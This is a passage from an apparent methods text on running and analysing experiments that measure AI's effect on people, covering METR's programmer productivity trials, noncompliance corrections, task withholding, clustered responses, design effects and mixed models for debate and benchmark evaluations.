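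These measures also have drawbacks. A prize for good performance makes participants try as hard as they would in real life, but it also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat. A long study in a real workplace is more realistic than an afternoon in a laboratory, but it gives people far more chances to share what they have learned.

### When the system changes

One of Paskov's interviewees, who worked on cybersecurity, noticed that a publicly available model was refusing more requests than it had when the team was designing its experiment, even though the model's name hadn't changed. Developers can also alter the standing instructions, safety filters or attached tools without telling anyone.

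An update that reaches everyone at the same time does limited damage if recruitment to all groups is spread evenly over the study. The estimate is then an average over the old and new versions, which is fair for that period but describes neither version. The damage is worse if the groups take part at different times. Suppose two chatbots, A and B, are equally good, and an update raises the success rate of both from 50% to 70%. If 80% of A's users take part before the update and 80% of B's users take part after it, their overall success rates are 54% and 66%. The 12-point difference comes entirely from when people took part. Randomising people to A and B within each week prevents this.

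The interviewees also wanted developers to guarantee access to a fixed version for as long as a study lasts. This requires the developer's cooperation, which may not be enough. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and access returned on 1 July. Any study using the model at the time would have lost its treatment partway through.

The interruption also created a *natural experiment*, in which events outside the researchers' control change who receives which treatment. One of Paskov's interviewees had recommended using companies' phased product launches in this way. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) describes how Yining Hua of Harvard used the shutdown. Programmers who had been using Fable 5 mostly switched to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the rate at which projects accepted their code barely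 changed. Starting to use a coding agent made a much bigger difference than which model it ran on.

A forced switch avoids one common bias, because the programmers didn't choose when to change models. But two and a half weeks is short, and work begun with one model may be accepted while the other is in use. The number of accepted contributions is also a rough measure of output, since AI can change how programmers divide their work into contributions.

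### People who know which group they are in

Drug trials give the comparison group a dummy pill so that nobody knows who is taking the real one. That is rarely possible when the treatment is a conversation. People told to write a program without AI may try less hard because they feel unfairly treated, or try harder to show they can do without it. People given a chatbot may trust it too much because they expect it to help. Psychologists call these *expectancy effects*.

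Blinding the graders to the conditions doesn't stop participants from acting on their expectations. Those expectations are part of what a company should measure if it wants to predict what will happen when it releases a chatbot, but they interfere with estimating the underlying model's capability. Their influence is easier to limit when a study compares two chatbots, because participants don't need to know which one they have.

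### METR's trial with 16 programmers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which the result was the opposite of what participants expected. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

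Each programmer listed real tasks from their own project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Because the tasks were defined before the coin flip, programmers couldn't make AI look more productive by splitting one task into several. The predictions also provided a measure of each task's difficulty that the coin flip couldn't have influenced.

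When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they couldn't use generative AI, including autocomplete based on a language model. They could still use search engines, some of which use AI internally.

The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. They logged their own time, including time spent on changes after another programmer reviewed the work. The estimand was the percentage change in average time when AI was allowed. In the raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI allowed. But those tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the predictions, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to 19%.

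Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The tasks the programmers expected to take longer usually did (predicted and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6 in both conditions), so they weren't bad at judging time in general. They misjudged how long the same work would have taken in the other condition, which they never observed.

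Participants knew the condition and logged their own hours, so their expectations could have affected the data. They expected AI to save time, which should have made AI look faster, but the times they logged were longer with AI. Participants may also have used AI more than they normally would because they were in an experiment about it. Some said they had, but the slowdown was similar among those who reported normal use.

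Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI was also unreliable (programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions), and over-optimism may have led them to use it where it didn't help. With only 16 programmers, the trial couldn't separate these explanations firmly. Its result applies to experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned against extending it to beginners, new projects or later models.

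### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

The 19% is the effect of *allowing* AI. Programmers sometimes ignored it when it was allowed, and a few used it when it wasn't. Statisticians call the effect of an offer the *intention-to-treat effect*. Employers often want to know this effect, because they can offer a tool but can't make everyone use it well. The effect of using the tool is harder to estimate, because people choose whether to use it.

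Researchers might offer half the participants in a trial a chatbot for a diagnosis task. Both groups would contain the same mix of three kinds of people.

| Kind of person | Share | Accuracy if offered the chatbot | Accuracy if not offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a chatbot either way | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Uses it only if offered | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Never uses it | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone | 100% | 54% | 48% |

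The offer raises accuracy by 6 points overall. All of that gain comes from the people in the middle row, because the offer changes nothing for anyone else. They make up 60% of participants, so their accuracy must rise by 6 / 0.6 = 10 points.

The researchers can't see which row a person belongs to, but they don't need to. In the offered group 80% use a chatbot, and in the comparison group 20% do. The difference is the share of people whose use depends on the offer:

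effect of use = (average outcome if offered − average outcome if not offered) / (share using if offered − share using if not offered)

Removing everyone who broke the rules instead would badly distort the result in the example. People who use a chatbot whether or not they are offered one are the weakest at the task, so removing them from the comparison group raises its accuracy from 48% to 52.5%. The same kind of people remain in the offered group, so the apparent effect shrinks from 6 points to 1.5. Removing the people who ignored the offer as well lowers the offered group's accuracy to 52.5%, and the effect disappears. Some of Paskov's interviewees proposed removing comparison-group members who used AI, and suggested the amnesty partly so that researchers could identify and exclude them. An amnesty is more useful for finding out how many people in the comparison group used AI, which the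 formula needs.

The correction depends on several assumptions besides random assignment:

- **The offer works only through use.** Suppose people who don't get the chatbot resent it and lose 3 points. The comparison group then scores 45%, the difference grows to 9 points, and the formula gives 15 instead of 10.
- **Nobody does the opposite of what they are told.** The formula fails if some people use a chatbot only when researchers forbid it.
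- **One person's use doesn't affect another's outcome.** If chatbot users share tips, the comparison group improves without any recorded use, and the formula has no way to correct for it.
- **The offer changes use substantially.** If 70% of one group and 60% of the other use a chatbot, the researchers divide by 0.1. A margin of error of 3 points becomes 30.

Use also has to mean roughly the same thing in both groups. If people in the comparison group ask a chatbot one quick question while the others chat for an hour, counting both as "users" makes the groups look more alike than they were, and the corrected effect may come out too large. Even when all the assumptions hold, the 10-point estimate applies only to people whose use depends on the offer. The 20% who would have found a chatbot anyway may gain more or less from it.

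Screen recordings from METR's trial allow a rough correction for noncompliance. Programmers didn't use AI in 16.4% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. Becker and colleagues found 3 cases of cheating in 54 recordings, a rate of 5.6% if all 54 showed tasks where AI was forbidden. AI use then differed between the two conditions by 83.6 − 5.6 = 78 percentage points, so the slowdown from using AI would be about 19 / 0.78 = 24%. This assumes that the recorded tasks were typical and that permission to use AI had no effect when programmers didn't use it.

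Poor compliance reduces statistical power, and dividing by the difference in use doesn't restore it. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is proportional to the inverse square of that difference. With a difference of 60 percentage points, as in the chatbot example, researchers need about 1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many participants as they would with perfect compliance.

### The tasks that stayed out of the second trial

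METR began a larger trial in August 2025, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain. It included 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR again randomised each task, but paid $50 an hour instead of $150. METR (2026) gives these estimates and confidence intervals for both trials:

| | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
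|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. The shift from +19% to −18% suggests that something changed, but the tools may not have been the only difference. The pay was lower, the returning programmers had chosen to come back, and they submitted different tasks. METR considers the new figures an unreliable guide to how much AI was speeding people up.

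The main reason is that more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the lower pay contributed.

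Suppose AI cuts completion time by 50% for 30% of tasks and by 5% for the rest, and all tasks take equally long without it. The true saving is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 5 = 18.5%. If programmers withhold every task in the first category from the study, the researchers will find a saving of 5%. Neither more data nor the compliance correction will fix this, because the withheld tasks were never randomized and so are in neither group.

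The size of the error depends on details that the researchers may not know. If programmers withhold only half of the tasks that AI would speed up greatly, the measured saving is 12.9%. If they withhold all of them and those tasks also take twice as long by hand as the others, the measured saving is 5%, while the true saving in total hours is about 26%. METR's 30% to 50% is a share of programmers, not of tasks, so it doesn't determine the size of the error. A reanalysis provides some evidence that the missing tasks matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 12% speed-up on submitted tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

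Some programmers also dropped tasks *after* the coin flip if it assigned them to work without AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned to that condition. This is a different error, because it biases the comparison even for the tasks that entered the trial. Suppose each condition has 100 tasks, half of which take 1 hour by hand and half 5 hours, and AI cuts the time for each by 20%. The average is then 2.4 hours with AI and should be 3 hours without it. But if programmers abandon half of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the average for finished tasks without AI is only 2.33 hours, so AI appears to make work 3% slower.

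METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the benefit. That seems right for the missing people and tasks, but it's less clear which way other problems bias the estimates. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so it wasn't clear how many hours to log. Others said the quality of their finished work differed between the conditions.

### Redesigns and later results

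METR listed six ways forward. Three are still experiments with people:

- **Shorter, more intensive trials**, perhaps with higher pay, would give participants less reason to avoid the condition without AI.
- **Randomising programmers instead of tasks** would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But more people might refuse to join if they could end up with no AI at all, and the trial would have less statistical power.
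- **Giving everyone the same task** would take the choice away from participants. It would also give up the main attraction of the original design, which was that people did their own real work.

The other proposals were to analyse records of how programmers use AI, to write better questionnaires, and to keep testing what AI agents can do on their own.

METR had already started analysing such records. A study in its *Notes*, published a week before the list, used 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for an upper limit on the time saved. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the *value* of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The two can differ because AI makes it quick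 to do things that were hardly worth doing before, such as building an attractive dashboard for a small dataset.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for the survey responded, so selection is a problem here too. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may be better calibrated, or they may have learned which answer to expect. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff as weak evidence about risk, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

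A trial can't test whether AI has sped up a whole company, because there is no second copy of the company without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on internal evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative from the published version. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

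METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) returns to random assignment but drops the condition without AI. Participants all had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster, and METR assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

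Participants in this design couldn't hold back tasks and didn't have to work without AI, which removed two of the main reasons for staying out of the earlier trial. The estimand also changed. The 1.8 measures the advantage of one model over another on one task with a clear score, so it can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown from 2025. It also doesn't contradict Hua's finding that losing Fable 5 barely affected how much code projects accepted. The older models in the two studies were different, and a programmer who finishes an optimisation task sooner may still wait just as long for a colleague to review the result.

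## Responses that are not independent

METR's first trial recorded 246 task times from only 16 programmers. A slow programmer's times all tend to be long, so researchers learn less about programmers in general from her fifteenth time than from one time by a new programmer. The standard formulas for confidence intervals assume that observations are independent. When observations are correlated, the formulas usually give intervals that are too narrow, so researchers are more likely to mistake chance differences for real ones.

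Responses in a debate experiment can depend on each other in four ways at once. Suppose ten judges each decide 50 debates. A judge who tends to believe confident debaters will do so repeatedly, so her verdicts will be similar. Several judges may see debates about the same question, and a misleading question will fool many of them. Turns within a debate also depend on each other, since a debater who opens with a weak argument may spend the later turns defending it. If people argue live, the participants also affect each other's behaviour. A sharp question from the judge changes the debate, and a debater who lies well raises the error rate of every judge she meets.

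Responses from the same person, to the same question or within the same group tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call *clustering*. Researchers therefore have to choose a *unit of analysis*, which is what they count as one observation: a person, a conversation, a turn or a question.

### The design effect

Let each judge give *m* verdicts, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two verdicts by the same judge. The variance of her average contains *m* terms for the single verdicts and *m*(*m* − 1) terms for the pairs:

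Var(average) = [*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ²] / *m*² = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Independent verdicts would give σ²/*m*. The factor in square brackets, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*, and dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective number. With 50 debates per judge and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so 500 verdicts carry about as much information as 85 independent ones. Researchers could collect the same 500 verdicts in other ways:

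| Judges | Debates each | Design effect | Effective verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5.9 | 85 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.9 | 263 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.4 | 357 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.0 | 500 |

When the correlation between a judge's verdicts is ρ = 0.1, her verdicts are never worth more than 1/ρ = 10 independent ones, however many debates she decides. Even a correlation this small greatly reduces the effective sample size when *m*, the number of debates per judge, is large.

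If five of the ten judges use one protocol and five use another, and the protocols are equally good, a test that treats the 500 verdicts as independent will find a statistically significant difference about 42% of the time instead of 5%. The false positive rate rises less in a within-subject design, where each judge uses both protocols. METR's trial used this design, so the relevant variation was in AI's effect from one programmer to another.

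### A check on the medical study

In Bean's GPT-4o group, 260 people gave two responses and 80 gave one, for a total of 600 responses from 340 people. When people contribute unequal numbers of responses, the *m* in the formula becomes the sum of the squared numbers divided by their sum, which in this case is 1,120 / 600 = 1.87. The design effect is then 1 + 0.87ρ. With a correlation of 0.3, the 600 responses would be equivalent to about 476 independent responses.

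The tests that Bean and colleagues describe don't account for multiple responses coming from the same person. Their chi-squared tests treat the 600 responses in each group as if each came from a different person. Their bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data at random, redraws conversations when it should redraw people.

The mistake can't have changed the main result. With at most two responses per person, the variance can at most double. The published interval for the comparison group's odds ratio for naming a relevant condition was 1.45 to 2.13. Doubling the variance widens it to about 1.34 to 2.31, which still excludes 1.

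The study's ten scenarios are a bigger concern because about 60 people in each group answered each one, and correcting for multiple answers from the same person does not correct for multiple answers to the same scenario. Some other studies of people working with AI account for both. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants reviewed four randomly chosen patient cases, and the analysis allowed for variation between cases and between respondents. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, also allowed for variation between participants and between questions.

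### Clark's fallacy

Psychologists argued about this problem long before chatbots. Suppose a researcher asks whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, using 20 of each. If the verbs she picked happen to be slightly rarer words, nearly everyone will be slower on them. Testing more people will make her more certain of a difference that is specific to those 40 words.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A *fixed* factor includes every level the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, such as the two versions of a chatbot in a trial. A *random* factor is a sample from a larger population. Researchers already treated participants as random, but they treated words as fixed even though they drew conclusions about language as a whole.

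The customary test, known as F₁, averages over words and compares the effect with the variation between people. A second test, F₂, averages over people and compares the effect with the variation between words. Clark proposed combining them:

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) recount in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* that the field settled for a weaker rule, accepting a result if F₁ and F₂ were each significant. But if both equal 6, each passes a typical threshold of about 4, while min F′ is only 3. Passing both tests separately therefore doesn't show that an effect holds for new people and new words together.

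Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to measure false positive rates. In extreme cases, using F₁ or F₂ alone produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. They also found that min F′ is too conservative when words vary little or when the effect varies little between people.

Later methods put both samples into one analysis. *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) showed how to fit such models with modern software. "Crossed" means that many people respond to the same items and each person responds to many items. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) made the same case to social psychologists, who often show participants a few photographs of faces and draw conclusions about whole ethnic groups.

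### The variance when people and questions are both samples

Let *p* people take part, half with system A and half with system B, and let everyone answer the same *q* questions. Person *i*'s score on question *j* is the average for her system plus four other quantities:

- *a*ᵢ is her general ability, which varies between people with standard deviation σₐ.
- *b*ⱼ is how easy the question is.
- *d*ⱼ is how far A's advantage on this question departs from its average advantage Δ. It varies between questions with standard deviation σ_d. Half of it raises the scores of A's users and half lowers the scores of B's.
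- *e*ᵢⱼ is the remaining noise, with standard deviation σₑ.

Subtracting B's average score from A's gives

estimate = Δ + (average *a* in group A − average *a* in group B) + average *d* + (average *e* in A − average *e* in B)

The *b*ⱼ have disappeared, because both groups answered the same questions. Each group has *p*/2 people, so the variance of its average ability is 2σₐ²/*p*, and the difference between two groups has twice that. The noise works the same way, with *q* scores per person. The average of the *d*ⱼ has variance σ_d²/*q*. So

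Var(estimate) = 4σₐ²/*p* + σ_d²/*q* + 4σₑ²/(*pq*)

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give equivalent formulas for this and many other designs. They code the two conditions as +1 and −1, so their standard deviation for the varying effect is half of σ_d.

Adding participants shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one. If A's advantage varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error with ten questions is at least 0.15/√10 ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points, however many people take part. The table uses σₐ² = 0.025 (equivalent to a ρ of about 0.1 for right-or-wrong answers) and σₑ² = 0.20.

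| People | Questions | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 8.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 6.4 points |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 5.2 points |
| 4,000 | 10 | 40,000 | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 4.2 points |
| 400 | 40 | 16,000 | 2.9 points |

A hundred people answering 40 questions give a more precise estimate than 4,000 people answering ten, with a tenth of the answers. The floor also limits statistical power. If A's true advantage is 10 points, a study with ten such questions has at most about a 47% chance of detecting it, however many people take part. Westfall, Kenny and Judd describe this limit in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, and Judd and colleagues say many researchers assume that enough participants will always overcome it. They cite a meta-analysis in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 targets, their word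 for whatever participants respond to.

Bean's result also passes a rough version of this test. The comparison group led by about 14 points at naming conditions. If the only noise came from 2,400 separate responses, the 95% interval would run from about 9 to 19 points. If the gap also varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval would run from about 3 to 25. The 15 points are an assumption, but the wider interval is closer to what we can conclude from ten scenarios about medical problems in general.

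The floor doesn't apply if researchers care only about the questions they used. A hospital that wants to know how people handle ten specific emergencies can drop the σ_d²/*q* term, as long as it limits its conclusion to those ten. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that psychologists often ran item tests they didn't need, because matching or counterbalancing the items already controlled for differences between them. In the derivation above, using the same questions in both groups removes *b*ⱼ, the differences in difficulty, but not *d*ⱼ, so their argument works only if the treatment has much the same effect on every question. That assumption is risky for a chatbot, which may help much more with gallstones than with tinnitus.

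Researchers can add items to a study without asking each participant to answer more of them. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 people give 15 responses each. The study covers 15 items if everyone gets the same ones and 450 if everyone gets different ones, but writing 450 may be impractical. Three groups of ten people, each with its own 15 items, would cover 45. This compromise is often the realistic choice for medical scenarios, which doctors have to write and check.

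### Averages, robust errors and models

The simplest remedy is to *average each person's responses* and analyse the averages. Ten judges then count as ten observations, however many debates they decided. This handles dependence among each person's responses but, like Clark's F₁, ignores variation between questions. It also gives equal weight to a person with two responses and a person with 50, unless the researcher adds weights.

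*Cluster-robust standard errors* keep the individual responses. The ordinary formula assumes that errors in different responses are unrelated. The robust formula multiplies the errors of every pair of responses in a cluster and adds the products to the variance. If a judge tends to err in the same direction, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. A two-way version accounts for both people and questions by adding the variance clustered by person to the variance clustered by question, then subtracting the part counted twice.

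*Generalised estimating equations*, common in medical research, estimate the average effect in a population using a guess about how responses within a cluster correlate. A poor guess makes the estimate somewhat less precise, but the confidence intervals remain valid if there are enough clusters. The standard version handles one kind of cluster, so it suits repeated visits by patients better than judges crossed with questions.

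*Mixed models* estimate the treatment effect along with how much people and questions vary. They readily handle crossed samples and unequal numbers of responses, but they rely on more assumptions, usually including normally distributed abilities.

For right-or-wrong outcomes, a mixed model and estimating equations can give different answers that are both correct. Suppose a chatbot multiplies each person's odds of success by 2.7, and people differ widely in ability (a standard deviation of 2 on the logarithm of the odds). The odds ratio for the population is only about 1.9, because many people are so likely to succeed or fail that the chatbot hardly changes their chances. A mixed model typically estimates the 2.7, and estimating equations estimate the 1.9. Someone forecasting how many extra people will succeed needs the population figure. Comparing odds ratios from studies that used different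 methods can be misleading.

All of these methods work poorly with few clusters. Robust standard errors tend to be too small because, for example, ten judges are too few to show how much judges vary. Using the *t* distribution helps a little, widening a 95% interval for an average over ten judges from 1.96 standard errors either way to 2.26. Economists and statisticians have developed further corrections, but none is a substitute for having more judges.

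A *randomisation test* shows this limit. It compares the observed difference between protocols with the differences under every other possible assignment of judges. With three judges per protocol, there are 20 possible assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. The result therefore cannot be significant at the 5% level, however many debates each judge evaluates. With five judges per protocol, there are 252 possible assignments, and the smallest p-value is 2/252 ≈ 0.008.

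*The Convention Gap* (2026), a study of people playing a cooperative card game with each other or with an AI, had the same shortage. One analysis tested whether people's results with AI partners changed with experience, but it used data from only 10 participants, and the model gave no usable fit. The researchers did not simplify the model to get an estimate, so the paper makes no claim about a trend.

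### The dispute over "maximal" models

Anyone who fits a mixed model has to decide what may vary between participants. Barr and colleagues explain the choice with seven cats that eat two recipes over 28 days, 56 meals in all. A *random intercept* for each cat accounts for some cats eating more than others at every meal, and a *random slope* accounts for differences in how much each cat prefers one recipe. Leaving out the slopes makes the 56 meals look like far stronger evidence about cats in general than seven cats can provide.

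Leaving out the slope for questions amounts to setting σ_d to zero in the variance formula, which removes the floor from the calculated standard error. With 400 people and ten questions, the calculated standard error would be about 2.1 points, when the true value is 5.2. If the two systems were equally good on average, the test would give a false positive more than 40% of the time.

Barr and colleagues recommended the "maximal" model, which includes every random slope the design allows. In their simulations, models with only random intercepts could have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates, while maximal models lost little power even when the extra slopes weren't needed.

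Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, disputed that the loss was small. They simulated 50 people responding to 20 items in two conditions, with an average effect of 25 milliseconds that didn't vary between people or items. The maximal model detected the effect 36.4% of the time, and the model with only intercepts 45.5%. The maximal model's false-positive rate was 3.0%, below the intended 5%. They recommended starting with the maximal model and using a lenient statistical test to remove parts that the data don't support. When slopes varied slightly, this procedure gained power and had a false-positive rate close to the maximal model's worst.

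Maximal models can also be impossible to fit. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), an experiment with three factors can require 90 parameters, and the fitting software often fails to converge. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) lists researchers' responses, including deleting slopes at random and ignoring the warnings. *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015) proposes a more orderly approach, which is to first set the correlations between random effects to zero and then drop components that aren't significant.

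For tests of AI systems, the two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Correlations between random effects are usually the least important part of the model, so researchers can drop them first. But a non-significant slope for the treatment across questions is weak grounds for removing that slope, because ten questions are too few to show that an effect doesn't vary. Losing nine points of power matters, but declaring that an oversight protocol works because it suited ten questions is worse. Researchers should also write down in advance the order in which they will simplify the model, so that nobody can choose the version with the best p-value.

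### Guidance for AI evaluations

Responses can also lack independence in tests without people. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats benchmark questions as a sample from a larger population and recommends clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems, each in ten languages. On Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. That implies a design effect of about 3.5, which makes the 2,500 answers equivalent to roughly 710 independent ones. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

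Miller also shows that repetition reduces only the noise in a model's score. If a model answers each question *K* times, the variance of its average score is [Var(question difficulty) + average noise/*K*] / *n*, where *n* is the number of questions. In his example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds. A study reaches the same limit when it recruits more people to answer the same ten questions. To compare two models, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question, which removes shared difficulty just as *b*ⱼ disappeared from the derivation.

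*evalci* (2026) implements methods like these in free software and acknowledges that every routine in it is decades old. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies crossed models to studies in which language models are the subjects. It treats each separately started session as the unit and crosses sessions with questions. It warns that language models often vary less than people do, which can make effects look large, and that big samples of dependent responses easily produce statistically significant results.

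*Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to report what they assumed about independence and clustering, how they checked those assumptions, and how a violation would change the interpretation. This information is useful because readers can't work out the effective sample size from the total number of responses.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments with people, recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05. Under the randomisation test described above, ten judges split between two protocols could never reach that threshold, but twelve could, since their smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. If researchers randomise whole groups to limit spillover, the analysis has to treat those groups as the clusters, because protocols were assigned to groups rather than to individuals.

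### Turns and partners

Analysing turns gives researchers more data points than analysing conversations, but it gives most weight to talkative users. Suppose a chatbot makes one error in a two-turn conversation and none in an 18-turn conversation. Its error rate is 5% per turn (1 of 20), but 25% when averaged across conversations (the average of 50% and 0%). A chatbot can also change how long people talk, so a comparison per turn partly measures its effect on conversation length. When researchers randomise people, clustering by person accounts for the dependence among all the turns and conversations a person produces.

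Partners are harder to handle because they don't form separate groups. In a live debate experiment, a debater may face 15 judges, and each judge may hear several debaters. Psychologists who study such pairs, or *dyads*, split the variation in responses into effects of one person, effects of the partner, and effects specific to the pair. Judd and colleagues describe a study in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. The rater accounted for 15% of the variance and the face for 26%. The largest share, 33%, came from particular raters liking particular faces, and the rest was error.

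Suppose 60 judges each decide one debate, and four people take turns debating a fixed AI opponent, so each person debates 15 times. The judges decide independently, but verdicts on debates with the same person can be correlated. If differences between the four people account for a tenth of the variance, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4, and the 60 verdicts carry about as much information as 25 independent ones. If judges discuss a case before giving one joint verdict, the panel is the unit of analysis. When the same AI model argues in every debate, the sample contains only one AI debater, and the results apply only to that model until researchers test others.

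The results of opponents in the same debate are also dependent, but in the opposite direction, because one wins exactly when the other loses. If models A and B meet in 100 debates, counting 100 results for A and another 100 for B doubles the data without adding information. Treating the two sets as independent makes the standard error of the difference in win rates too small by a factor of 1.4.

*The Convention Gap* shows how much an outcome can depend on the pair of players. When people played cards that no hint had pointed to, 77.7% of 484 plays succeeded with human partners, but only 15.7% of 778 did with AI partners. The paper estimates uncertainty in its models of card choice by resampling whole games and whole players, because moves within a game depend on each other and the same people play many games.

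### Staircases

Some experiments deliberately make responses depend on each other. Researchers who study hearing use an *adaptive staircase* to find the quietest tone a person can detect. In a common version, two correct answers in a row make the next tone quieter, and one wrong answer makes it louder. If the person is right with probability *P*, the tone is as likely to get quieter as louder when *P*² = 0.5, so it settles around the loudness at which she is right 70.7% of the time.

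The same procedure could measure how subtle a flaw in an AI's argument can be before a judge misses it. It is efficient because each judge spends most of her trials near the limit of her ability. But it pushes everyone's accuracy towards 70.7%, so comparing accuracy between two protocols would show almost nothing, even if one helped a lot. The comparison should instead use the difficulty at which each judge settles, with one value per judge and protocol. The individual trials aren't separate evidence for that comparison.

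A researcher can also use all the trials to fit a curve relating difficulty to accuracy. Ordinary fitting methods still apply because the staircase chooses each level using only earlier answers, which adds nothing to the likelihood (the probability of the observed answers given a particular curve). But estimates can be biased when there are few trials, especially estimates of how steep the curve is. Learning and fatigue cause a different error, because they change the judge's ability during the session and the staircase then tracks a level that keeps changing.

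### Sampling with people

A person can also be a step in an algorithm. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* methods draw samples from a complicated distribution. They keep a current item, propose a random change to it, and accept or reject the change by a rule that favours more probable items. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (Sanborn and Griffiths, 2007), a person makes that decision. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose which of two stick figures looked more like a given animal, such as a giraffe. The chosen figure became the current one, and the computer proposed a variation of it.

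If π(*x*) is how strongly the person associates figure *x* with giraffes, and *x*′ is the proposal, the method assumes that she accepts with probability

π(*x*′) / [π(*x*′) + π(*x*)]

If the proposal is three times as giraffe-like as the current figure, she picks it 75% of the time. The computer must also be as likely to propose *x*′ from *x* as *x* from *x*′. If figures already occur in proportion to π, moves from *x* to *x*′ then happen at a rate proportional to π(*x*)π(*x*′) / [π(*x*) + π(*x*′)]. The rate is the same in both directions, so the proportions don't change. After enough choices, the figures in the chain form a sample of what she thinks giraffes look like, including variations she could never have described.

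The accuracy of the sample depends on the assumption about choices. A participant who chooses more consistently than assumed might pick the better figure 90% of the time when the ratio is 3 to 1. This corresponds to replacing π with π², so the chain makes her idea of a giraffe look narrower than it is.

Successive figures resemble each other because each is a small variation of the last, and a rejected proposal repeats the current figure. This resemblance over time is *autocorrelation*. The effective sample size is

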